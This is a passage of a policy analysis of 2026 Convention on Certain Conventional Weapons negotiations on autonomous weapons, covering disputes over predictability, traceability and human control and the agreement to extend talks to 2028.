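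The report kept the draft's structure. When the chair presented it the following week, he described prohibitions, human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, and finally responsibility and accountability. The United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, shows that the report also kept some of the draft's wording. The measures to reduce risk still depend on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and "anticipated effects" in different circumstances.

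It is less clear what happened to the wording of the ban. Human Rights Watch mentions restrictions on systems that cannot comply with the law of war, which would cover a weapon whose effects nobody could limit. But neither it nor the chair quotes the phrase "cannot be anticipated and limited".

Losing "predictability" may therefore matter less than it seems, because a requirement to understand anticipated effects serves much of the same purpose. Losing "traceability" is probably worse, because no similar requirement appears to ensure that investigators can get the weapon's records.

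### Whether existing law is enough

Russia told the same meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. In its view, the law of war already applies to these weapons, human control ensures that armies comply with it, and each state should decide what form that control takes. The United States also considers existing law sufficient, according to a March 2026 Reuters report carried by ThePrint. Turkey joined the consensus in September on the understanding that the text created no new obligations. According to another United Nations transcript, it told the meeting that references to human judgement and control set no new legal standards.

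These states have a point about the ban. The ICRC derives it largely from existing law, so an indiscriminate weapon is already illegal without a new treaty. But existing law does not specify how long a drone may search or how large an area it may cover. One army could decide in good faith that it can justify at most half an hour, while another decides on three days. Austria warned in September against leaving such questions to a "myriad of national approaches".

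Some delegations also objected that terms such as "human control" do not appear in the existing law of war. Pakistan replied that states should ask whether a safeguard meets present challenges, not whether its wording is old (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). Pakistan's reply is persuasive because rules written for rifles did not need to specify how long a weapon could search for a target.

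Varella also reports that the United States proposed replacing "human control" with "good faith human judgement and care", which many delegations rejected as too weak. An officer can trust a bad weapon in good faith, but his sincerity does not protect the people it hits. "Care" might require him to check the test results first, but the phrase does not require him to be able to control the weapon.

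Russia also argued that autonomous weapons could considerably reduce harm to civilians in war. This may prove true for some weapons, but it is a prediction about their effects, so a government that relies on it needs the same test evidence it would need to meet a predictability requirement.

### Two more years

The convention's members met again from 16 to 20 November 2026. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiations on binding rules, and campaigners wanted a treaty within a year. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relies on Reuters. Decisions need consensus, so one objection would have blocked the proposal.

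Early on 21 November, the conference agreed on a compromise. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that states will "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. According to Anews, the expert group will develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol.

The ICRC regretted the outcome and again called for a ban on unpredictable weapons. It contrasted them with a bullet, which follows a predictable path. Some lawful weapons are less predictable than a bullet. An artillery crew, for example, knows how widely its shells scatter but not exactly where each one will land.

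The expert group can put predictability back into the text before 2028, and it could also specify how predictable a weapon must be and who must have the evidence. But it works by consensus too, so any state that wanted the word removed in September can block its return.
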